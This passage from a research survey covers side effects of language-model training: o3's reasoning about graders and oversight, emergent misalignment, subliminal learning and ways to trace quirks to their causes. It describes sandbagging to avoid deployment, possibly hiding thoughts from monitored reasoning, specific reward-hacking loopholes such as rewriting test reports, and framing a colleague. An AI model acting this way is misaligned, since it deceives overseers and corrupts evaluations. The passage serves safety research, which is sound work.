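The same stage of o3's training had a more consequential side effect. As training went on, the model reasoned more about how someone might grade or monitor it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, whose study is mainly about this effect, call it metagaming, a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the story. It covers any reasoning about feedback or oversight that the scenario itself doesn't mention, even if the model is wrong about the grader or has no view on whether it is in a test.

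Training that scores only results could plausibly encourage this. Suppose a task is ambiguous, and only one of its two readings passes the hidden tests. By reasoning about what the tests probably check, a model might pick the right reading 70% of the time instead of 50%. If a pass scores 1, that adds 0.2 to the average reward, as much as the bonus for creature metaphors in the earlier example, and the gain would recur on every ambiguous task.

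Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. They gave each version difficult engineering problems and scenarios in which a model can behave deceptively or break rules. A language model then marked the reasoning samples that contained metagaming, and the rate rose on both sets of tasks. The rate of a narrower sign, reasoning that mentions a possible test of the model's alignment, rose from 2% to 20.6% in the behaviour scenarios and stayed at zero on the engineering problems. The model had not trained on any scenarios like the behaviour ones.

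In one scenario, which tests whether a model will falsify a log after recording values above a permitted limit, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that the model mentioned everything more often because it was writing more.

Another scenario shows that the increase depended on what was at stake. The researchers told the model that it was taking a test and that scoring above some threshold would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Remarks about the evaluation became much more common over training. When the researchers changed only the rule, so that scoring below the threshold would prevent deployment, the increase disappeared, even though the model was still told it was taking a test. If the remarks were just a verbal habit triggered by the word "test",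 they should have increased in both versions.

Training seems to have made the model raise the subject of testing more often, but its ability to tell tests from real use when asked directly did not improve much over the same period. It also began to search its working environment for a "grader" that it assumed was there.

Metagaming increased, but in many of the scenarios where it was common, the model broke rules about as often as before or more often. The researchers found no sign that the model had taken on a malicious character, and it rarely succeeded in cheating during training. They worry that a model may behave well only because it thinks someone is watching. Tests would then overstate how well it behaves when it believes nobody is.

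Later training, including safety training, did not reliably remove the habit. The table compares the model at the end of the capabilities stage with the o3 that OpenAI released.

| Scenario | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task that cannot be done | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Test where a high score prevents deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
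| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The last row may show a success, or the model may have learned to leave such thoughts out of its reasoning text while still acting on them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell which. Penalising the reasoning text directly could make such omissions worse, because a model can avoid the penalty by no longer writing the thoughts down.

The study's evidence is strongest for the increase in metagaming. OpenAI has seen the same rise in more recent training runs, so it was not unique to o3. The cause is less certain, because the study does not compare the rewards of rollouts with and without metagaming. The researchers chose the five scenarios they analysed most closely for technical convenience, so these are not a representative sample.

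Metagaming appears to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI flagged and confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of its employees' recent Codex conversations and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in a sample of public traffic. The two rates come from different models and are not comparable. Both count only what the monitor flagged, and the odd vocabulary makes metagaming harder to flag. A search for "reward" or "test" would miss a sentence about "watchers" or a "scoreboard", and the researchers learned what these words had come to mean only after extensive manual reading.

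## Whether side effects can be predicted before training

OpenAI found the goblin references by counting words in the output of finished models, and it recognised GPT-4o's flattery only after releasing the update. Cases like these are a biased sample that makes side effects look less predictable than they may be, because a company that foresees a side effect and prevents it has little reason to publish the fact. Controlled experiments are a fairer test. Researchers train one model on data they choose and a second on similar data without the suspected cause, then compare the two. They can then ask whether a person or a method could have predicted the difference before training.

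A reliable forecast of side effects would be useful to developers. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) mention in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills, which turned out after deployment to have made the model more dishonest. The discovery improved the post-training of Opus 4.8, but people were already using Opus 4.7.

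### Insecure code and bad advice

The best-known controlled example is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow fault makes a model misbehave broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security hole that the user had not asked for. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), they found the effect by accident, so they had not predicted it.

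In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked them 44 questions chosen to bring out misbehaviour. Only the copies trained on wrong answers were broadly misaligned. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

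Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with reinforcement learning by training o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A score contains far less information than a written example, so they suspect that the model already had some representation of bad behaviour that training could easily strengthen. They found a candidate for this representation in GPT-4o by examining its activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour.

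Later work suggests that the effect is more complicated. Wang and colleagues could fully suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code by training on 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly quick recovery, but traces most of it to a difference in answer length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could make a model misaligned, realign it and make it misaligned again. Someone predicting the side effects from the meaning of the examples would have missed the role of length.

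Training on harmless data, such as preferences in matters of taste, can also produce misaligned answers. *Position* (2026), a paper that asks for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports that 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) were classed as misaligned after fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences, and 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) after fine-tuning on scatological ones. Another study had reported 4.01% after training on deliberately bad code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that models with similar overall rates can differ greatly in which behaviours have changed, so even a correct forecast of the rate would not tell a developer which behaviours to expect.

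Some safeguards weaken under almost any further training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless tasks such as maths tutoring weakens safeguards unpredictably. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on either secure or insecure code and measured how often it gave unsafe answers to adversarial prompts. The rate rose from 40.75% to 45.40% after training on insecure code and to 47.85% after training on secure code. Someone judging the datasets by code quality would have wrongly expected the insecure code to raise the rate more.

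### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A careful reader of insecure code might suspect that something was wrong, but the training data in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, show no sign of a problem. A teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for a particular animal, writes data that never mention the trait, such as sequences of numbers. A student model trained on these data picks up the trait. Researchers have also passed on misalignment and a preference for certain trees this way.

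A method that Ye and colleagues borrow from other researchers helps explain how this is possible. For a prompt x and an answer y, it calculates

log p(y | s, x) − log p(y | x),

where p is the teacher's probability of giving the answer and s is a system prompt that gives the teacher the trait. The result is positive if having the trait makes the answer more likely. Suppose the difference averages only 0.01, so that each answer is about 1% more likely from a teacher with the trait. Nobody could notice that by reading. Over 8,747 examples, however, the differences add up to about 87, which makes the whole dataset roughly 10³⁸ times as probable from a teacher with the trait as from one without it. Training uses the whole dataset, so it can respond to a pattern that no single example reveals.

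The figure of 8,747 comes from a dataset that Wang, Xu and colleagues used to make Qwen3-14B favour Ronald Reagan. They tried to predict the effects of this dataset and three similar ones without training on them. Their method runs the untrained model on the data, averages its activations, and adds a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions. If the model then names Reagan as its favourite leader more often, they predict that training will have the same effect. The table shows how often the model named each favourite.

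| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

A keyword search and a reading by GPT-4o found nothing in any of the datasets, so predicting three of the four directions correctly is real progress. The predicted sizes are less reliable. The forecast for Reagan was far too low, and the researchers chose the multiple that gave the "best result" in each case. A developer who did not know the outcome might be unable to do that.

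A general effect of fine-tuning may partly explain the failed prediction for New York. Training on ordinary data, with no hidden preference, reduced the city's share even further, to 0.8%. The biased data may therefore have raised the share, as predicted, while fine-tuning itself lowered it by much more. A forecast based only on what is special about a dataset will miss this general effect.

### From cheating on tests to framing a colleague

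In the experiments on bad advice, researchers put the faults into the data or the grader themselves. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model could become misaligned by learning to cheat in the company's own training environments. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompt or through extra training documents, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

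Outsiders cannot repeat this on Claude, so Golechha, Black and Bloom, working at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried it on open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They used two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS. Their programming tasks had three loopholes: a model could submit an object that registers as equal to any correct answer, end the program with a success code before the tests ran, or rewrite the test report to say "passed". For comparison, they gave models the same training with the loopholes closed.

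Misalignment was not as easy to reproduce as cheating. The table shows the results for some of the models that learned to cheat. The overall score averages several tests, including one in which the model can frame a colleague.

| Model | How it knew of the loopholes | Overall misalignment | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
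| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, two runs | Documents | 12.8%, 10.0% | 65%, 39% |
| Olmo 32B, two runs | Documents | 6.3%, 5.7% | 25%, 15% |

Most of the effect comes from a single test. In the table's highest-scoring run, the model's rates on the four reported tests add up to 77 percentage points, 65 of them from framing a colleague. The comparison model for Olmo 7B also drifted towards misalignment, which makes Olmo 7B's increase less certain. The GPT-OSS models never learned to cheat from documents alone. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat and became significantly less misaligned by their measure.

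Golechha and colleagues also found that the documents raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had seen no such rise. Part of an increase that looks like a result of cheating may therefore come from training on documents about it.

Other studies suggest that learned cheating spreads most readily to behaviour that resembles it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that models which had learned one exploit often used or discovered others, and that student models trained on their output also cheated more. A developer who finds a model cheating in training can therefore reasonably expect more cheating elsewhere, but it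 is much harder to predict whether the model will also give malicious advice.

### Why the same data can have different effects

Golechha and colleagues suggest that open models may associate cheating with evil less strongly than Claude does. If they are right, two models can learn the same trick but generalize from it to different assistant personas. Several experiments support the general idea that a side effect depends on what the model associates with the training data.

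*Emergent misalignment and emergent alignment*, a commentary on the original work on insecure code, describes a second dataset from that work in which users ask for insecure code for educational purposes, such as teaching security. Training on these examples did not cause broad misalignment. Supplying a security hole on request suggests a helpful teacher rather than a malicious programmer hiding one.

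Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this observation into a technique. They train the model with an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction when they use the model. In their simplest experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and kept them in ordinary conversation. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model still often wrote in capitals afterwards, but almost always in English. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model wrote in Spanish with ordinary capitalisation.

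The mathematics of supervised fine-tuning suggests why. For each token in the example answer, training raises the token's score in proportion to

1 − p,

where p is the probability that the model already gives the token. Suppose that without an instruction the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 2%. The push towards that word is then 0.98. If the instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 95%, the push falls to 0.05, about a twentieth as much. The capital letters are still unexpected, so training continues to push towards them. This fits the explanation that Tan and colleagues propose, which is that an instruction makes the behaviour less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole.

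The technique also works against emergent misalignment. When the training data included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models learned to write insecure code but showed very little broad misalignment. The instruction had to describe the behaviour. One saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors worked, but a nearly identical one that didn't mention errors did not.

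Tan and colleagues then changed what an instruction meant to a model without changing its wording. They first trained a small Qwen model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculations for the trained model, but not for the original model, which had not learned them. Someone who could see only the training data could not have told the two cases apart.

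Inoculation would also have been a natural fix for the goblin habit. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) rewrote 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B so that the answers mentioned goblins. The trained model mentioned them in about half of its answers on one set of test questions. Inoculating the model by asking for goblins in the training prompts greatly reduced these mentions, as did subtracting a goblin score from the reward.

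Inoculation has limits. The instruction about Spanish made GPT-4.1 somewhat worse at learning capitals, and a prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model. Golechha and colleagues tried inoculation during reinforcement learning and got unclear results, and the highest rates on two of their tests occurred under inoculation prompts. Most importantly, a developer has to know which behaviour to describe, although an instruction about evil is general enough to cover many kinds of misconduct.

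### Forecasting a trait that has a name

If side effects depend on what the data means to the model, a forecast should examine the model as well as the data. Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, allow this. To build one for sycophancy, a researcher collects sycophantic and frank answers to the same questions, averages the model's activations over each group, and subtracts the frank average from the sycophantic one. The resulting vector is a direction that represents sycophancy in the model. Before training, a developer can check whether a new dataset shifts the model's activations in that direction.

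*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that such directions form early in pre-training and that vectors taken from early versions of a model still steer the finished assistant. Some traits may have no such direction, or one that is hard to find. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports traits for which the standard method yields no vector, although borrowing one from a related model can help.

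Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested how well persona vectors and rival methods forecast side effects. They trained four base models on one value at a time, using 49 values from the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and measured the effect of each on 66 values. They scored each change as a share of the largest change possible. For example, a model that acted on a value in 60% of test cases before training and 70% afterwards scores 0.25, because it gained 10 of a possible 40 percentage points.

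Each method predicted these changes from how similar two values were, on the assumption that training on one would strengthen the values most like it. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted the actual changes, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods based on activations reached 0.45. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because the similarity between two values is the same in both directions, while training on one can affect the other more than the reverse.

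If the measurements follow a normal distribution, a method with a correlation of 0.45 can correctly pick which of two pairs of values will show the larger side effect about 65% of the time, compared with 52% for the written descriptions and 50% for random guessing. This could help a developer decide what to test first, but the developer would still need to run the tests.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a named failure, such as deception, significantly more common. This is closer to the decision a developer faces. They collected more than 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures, and kept the strongest five models for the final test. A failure became more common in about 22% of the test cases.

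When frontier models were asked directly whether training would increase a particular failure, they did about as well as guessing. On a sample balanced so that guessing would score 50%, Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48.8%. A system that used more evidence scored 69.7%. In this system, a language model inspected the dataset and rated how strongly it encouraged the failure and misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical model then combined these ratings with how often the failure had appeared in other training runs and how prone the target model already was to it. Given one case where the failure increased and one where it didn't, the system assigned the higher probability to the first about 80% of the time.

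The system's probabilities were also more accurate than giving the same estimate every time. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. The system scored 0.134, roughly a fifth lower than the score of about 0.17 from always answering 22%.

The system is less specific than it appears from these figures. It relied almost entirely on the rating for general misbehaviour, which correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures. It mostly learned which datasets are harmful overall and which failures are common. Ten of the datasets contained faults that the researchers had planted, and another group mixed such faults into real training data, so forecasting the effect of a dataset that nobody suspects may be harder. The tests were multiple-choice questions. When the researchers used the forecasts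 to clean real training data, the improvement on those questions did not clearly carry over to open conversations.

Bhalla and colleagues report the most accurate forecasts. They studied Dolci, a public collection of paired answers used for preference training, in which a model learns to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one. They broke the model's activations into thousands of features, many of them interpretable, and recorded which were more common in the chosen answers. These differences explained 90% of the variation in how much groups of features changed after training (R² = 0.9). For changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, they explained 58%.

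Unlike a persona vector, this method does not require anyone to name the trait first. It showed that Dolci rewarded compliance with some unsafe requests, and the model did have weaker safeguards after training. It also picked out oddities such as agreeing with users' speculative physics. But the researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, so their high figures show only that a model learns what distinguishes the chosen answers, not that the method can predict effects on unrelated prompts, such as advice about robbing banks after training on insecure code.

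### When good behaviour spreads

Side effects can also be welcome. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model on OpenAI's usual kind of reinforcement learning data mixed with a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. On 44 of 53 other evaluations, it did better than a model given the same amount of training without these conversations. The evaluations covered deception, reward hacking and harmful advice, among other things.

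The improvement carried over between subjects. A model rewarded for good behaviour only in conversations about health became less deceptive and less prone to reward hacking elsewhere. When the added conversations left out health and science, answers about health still improved. The trained model was also harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile prompts, but no less responsive to helpful ones.

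This looks like emergent misalignment in reverse, and it gives developers a rough rule that rewarding good conduct in one area tends to improve conduct in others. But the rule came after the results, and the researchers write that the result for health "was initially surprising to us". The method also did not identify in advance the nine evaluations that would not improve.

The rule also has exceptions. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories or give problematic advice. Empathy is desirable, but a model can easily display it by agreeing with a distressed person.

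The rule is also unreliable when models read about good conduct instead of being rewarded for it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pre-training of fairly small models cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to repeat this with a model about the size of o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three were then trained in reasoning.

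The documents had the expected effect on questions that closely resembled them. In more realistic conversations, the two versions trained on documents mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the version trained without them. On one benchmark of concern for people's well-being, the version trained on documents about bad AI systems behaved better than the one trained on documents about good ones. On agentic tasks, the three versions were about equal on average. A forecast based on the smaller study would have been wrong about the size of most effects and the direction of at least one.

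### Traits that nobody has named

All the methods that forecast a trait by name are limited because someone has to supply the name. Ye and colleagues show how much this matters. They built a system that searches for training datasets with hidden side effects. Each dataset has only about 150 examples and is meant to read like ordinary training data. The search produced 6,575 datasets that each cause one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or answering as if it were the 19th century. One contains everyday questions and answers with no sign of distress, but a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

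The team then asked machine learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 of these datasets, choosing from the list of eight behaviours. The 21 who passed an attention check were correct in 63% of attempts, counting any behaviour that the dataset caused as a correct answer. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%. When only the behaviour that each dataset was built to cause counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

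Even the 86% figure needs some care, because about 67% of the datasets in the study made models more likely to resist shutdown. Someone who always predicted that effect would have beaten the human experts without reading anything, and GPT-5.6 Sol usually predicted it when it missed the intended behaviour. But the search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to guess, so people might do better on ordinary training data.

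Everyone in this test had a list of eight possibilities. A developer has no such list, and even one with 1,000 traits would probably omit goblins. A longer list would also produce more false alarms. Suppose a forecaster is right about 70% of the traits that will change and 70% of those that won't, which is roughly the accuracy of the system Chen and colleagues built. With 16 named failures, of which three or four will increase, it would correctly flag two or three and raise about four false alarms, few enough for a developer to test them all. With 1,000 possible traits, of which ten will change, it would correctly flag seven and raise about 300 false alarms.

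Chen and colleagues leave predicting unnamed failures to future work. They suggest forecasting whether a dataset will cause any misalignment at all, which their general rating might do. That could warn of something like emergent misalignment, but not of a harmless quirk such as a liking for goblins. Another approach is to train a model to predict what it would say after training on given examples. Tianyi Qiu's *Training model to predict its own generalization* reports some success with bad advice and trivial preferences. Qiu could not test the method on truly surprising side effects, having failed to reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

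Developers can read every example before supervised fine-tuning, but before reinforcement learning they can inspect only the prompts and the scorer. Nothing in the published parts of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt suggested goblins. Even the score is harder to predict in reinforcement learning. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), language models forecast the rest of a training run from its first fifth, and the best reached a skill score of about 0.65 on fine-tuning runs but only 0.43 on reinforcement learning runs. Most forecasts also cover only one dataset at a time, so they could miss effects like GPT-4o's flattery, which seems to have come from several changes acting together.

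A trial run on a small model can replace some of the guesswork. Ye and colleagues found their datasets using a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 72% of the datasets had the same side effect on all five other models they tried, the largest of which was eight times the size. Trial runs are most needed for side effects that are hard to guess, but are least dependable for these. When no automated reader had guessed a dataset's side effect, it appeared on all five models 53% of the time, compared with 84% when every reader had guessed it.

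## How the cause of a quirk is traced

Developers fail to predict many side effects of training, so they also have to work backwards from habits they find in a finished model. They ask whether the habit is real and new, where it is concentrated, which reward favours it, which training data contain it, and whether removing the suspected cause removes the habit. It makes sense to ask these questions in roughly that order, because counting words takes much less time and computing power than retraining a large model.

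### Is the habit real and new?

Comparing how often a habit appears before and after a new model version is released can mislead, because users' prompts can change too. If a popular fantasy film came out in the week of a launch, people would ask more about goblins, and even an unchanged model would mention them more often. Giving both versions the same prompts avoids this problem.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company predicts a new model's behaviour before releasing it. It takes recent conversations, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations with the GPT-5 series and compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour with the rates after release. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were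 roughly ten times larger. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* adds that, for behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time.

The replay would also have caught "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 before anyone had listed it as a fault. The model had learned to do sums with a browser tool while presenting this as a search. But the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The earlier replies in each conversation also come from the old model, so a habit that builds up as a model reads its own replies could look weaker than it is. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, replaying several turns brought no meaningful improvement, which suggests the problem is usually small.

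Someone still has to decide what to look for in the new replies. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) notes that human-written benchmarks can test only for risks people have already thought of. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to look for the differences instead. Two versions of a model answer the same prompts. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes how the versions differ. Another then tries to use the description to tell which version wrote new answers. The researchers keep the descriptions that pass a statistical test, set so that at most about 5% of those kept are expected to be false alarms.

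This method revealed a strange side effect of a small change. Pope and colleagues edited ten facts in Llama 3 8B by altering its weights directly, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model then brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in unrelated answers, and described entertainers as political figures. A standard yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change.

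The results of such a comparison depend on the prompts. The researchers also compared Llama 2 7B with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 descriptions based on personality prompts passed the test, but about 10 of the 50 based on another set of prompts did, because the retrained version more often left blanks or got facts wrong. A description that passes helps to tell the two versions apart, but it doesn't establish what caused the difference. The edit about Tirana is a likely cause of the Albanian drift, but the test doesn't confirm this.

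Researchers can also compare the internals of two versions of a model. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two versions give to possible next tokens and picks out the tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely. This should work well for rare words, since a change in probability is visible even when the word never appears in the output. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), Anthropic compared internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to follow how its awareness of being evaluated emerged during training. But Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that having a language model compare the outputs worked about as well as a method based on internal features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, adds that it is hard to tell which features of a fine-tuned model come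 from the fine-tuning.

### Where is it concentrated?

The next step is to split the counts by language, task, personality or system prompt. OpenAI got its first real lead on the goblins this way. But a developer who tries 40 splits on an evenly spread habit should expect about two to look significant at the usual 5% level.

A cluster may also reflect what its users like to talk about, as with the Nerdy personality. Running the same messages with and without the system prompt tests this. If the habit is more common with the prompt, the cause could be either the prompt's wording or the model's training with that prompt. Giving the same prompt to a version of the model saved before that training helps separate the two.

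### Which reward favours it?

Developers can use scores from training to look for the reward responsible for a quirk. Suppose a developer suspects that one reward signal gives higher scores to answers containing the word "goblin". The developer finds 100 tasks for which the model wrote answers both with and without the word. For each task, the developer picks one answer of each kind at random and compares their scores. The answer with "goblin" scores higher in 62 tasks and lower in 38.

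If the word made no difference, each task would be like the toss of a fair coin. The expected number of wins would be 50, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5.

The result is 2.4 standard deviations above the expected number. A fair coin gives a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 2.1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the developer suspected this signal from the start. Chance is much more plausible if the developer tested 20 signals and picked the most striking. With 20 independent signals, all unrelated to goblins, the probability that at least one gives such a result is 1 − 0.979²⁰, or about 35%. The simplest safeguard is to test the chosen signal again on new tasks.

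The size of the advantage matters too. Suppose that across 100 pairs, the goblin answers score 0.12 higher on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the average is 0.5/√100 = 0.05, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.22. With β at 0.05, the exact solution for reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of a goblin by about 1.5 at the low end and 81 at the high end. A hundred pairs can therefore be enough to show that a preference exists, but too few to show whether training would make goblins somewhat more common or far more common.

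The scorer may also be responding to something other than goblins. Suppose they tend to appear in playful asides, which make answers longer. The developer sorts the same 100 tasks by length:

| The goblin answer is | Tasks | Goblin answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 70 | 56 (80%) |
| Shorter | 30 | 6 (20%) |
| Total | 100 | 62 (62%) |

The longer answer wins 80% of the time, whether or not it contains the word "goblin". A preference for length therefore accounts for all 62 wins. If the scorer had responded only to the word, the goblin answers would have won about 62% of the time in both rows. Length is a plausible cause because *One Bias After Another* found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted in five high-quality reward models.

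Penalising the word would leave the preference for length in place, so the developer needs to know what the scorer responds to. To find out, the developer changes one feature of an answer and keeps the rest the same. A language model usually does the rewriting, and it may change other things too. *RATE* (2024) therefore rewrites each answer twice, once to change the feature and once to change it back, and compares the scores of the two rewrites. For leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller with this method than in a plain comparison of long and short answers.

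Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used three rewriting models from different companies and also automated the search for features that might raise the score. A language model proposes features, tests them, and varies the most promising ones. On questions about political opinions, the search found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, scored answers higher when they had triple spaces between the words. The search had started from a typing error in one sampled answer.

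The same search found that the reward model gave higher scores to answers about events that never happened when they included unsourced quotations from officials. The researchers then tested invented details in general and found an average advantage of 2.52. On the Bradley–Terry scale, this predicts that a rater would choose the invented details about 93% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, preferred them in only 16% of cases. The finding about quotations was correct but too narrow, and correcting only for quotations would have left most of the problem in place.

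### Which data carry it?

A developer can search training data for a word more easily than for a general tendency. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) counted several such tendencies in 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair was heavy with jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Yet reward models trained on the dataset disagreed with most people on more than half of the test pairs that differed in jargon. A slight imbalance in the data can therefore accompany a large error in the model, which makes the data responsible easy to overlook.

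Researchers use training-data attribution to look for the individual examples that caused a quirk. A common approach is to calculate each example's gradient, the direction in which it pushes the model's weights, and compare it with the direction that would make the quirk more likely. Examples that push the weights in a similar direction are possible causes.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested this approach on a habit with a known cause. A small Qwen model first learned from ten examples to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Early in reinforcement learning, some rollouts containing "QZXBT" received a bonus. Standard attribution methods picked out the rewarded rollouts at four to five times the rate expected by chance. But ranking rollouts by gradient size alone, with no information about the habit, did almost as well.

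A group of rollouts with equal scores produces no update. The bonus made scores unequal, which produced larger gradients. The methods had mostly identified the steps at which the model learned something. Within those steps, they did no better than chance, because every rollout in a step shared one gradient. Nautiyal then calculated a gradient for each rollout, but the results changed between training runs, and even between fresh samples from the same model. The gradients of the "QZXBT" tokens gave a more consistent signal, so attribution to single tokens may work better than to whole answers.

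Attribution worked better in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traced the influence of training pairs on a model's safety behaviour and found that some pairs mainly affected features they were not meant to affect. Retraining without these pairs raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. Other habits may not come from a small set of examples. Nautiyal cites a study by Blank and colleagues in which sycophancy was spread so widely through the preference data that filtering it out would have required discarding much of the dataset.

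### Does removing the suspect remove the habit?

Retraining the model without the suspected cause gives the strongest evidence. In an earlier, very similar experiment, Nautiyal removed the rewarded rollouts and retrained the model three times. The habit became less frequent by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Removing the same number of other rollouts made no difference, so losing data alone did not cause the drop.

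Chance can spoil this test as well. In Nautiyal's main experiment, three runs that differed only in their random seed produced models that showed the habit in 100%, 40% and 70% of test answers. A developer who retrained a model once without the suspected cause, and saw the habit fall from 100% to 40%, could not be sure that the removal had any effect. The developer would need to repeat the training several times both with and without the suspected cause, which is practical for a small model but seldom for a large one.

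The retraining also has to start from a version of the model that hasn't been exposed to the suspected cause. Even if the quirk then disappears, other training changes can't be ruled out, because several may have combined to produce it, as seems to have happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### Anthropic's auditing game

Researchers usually can't check their diagnosis of a real quirk against a known cause. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic made such a check possible by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking four teams to investigate it. The model's objective was to exploit the biases of reward models, whether or not users wanted the result.

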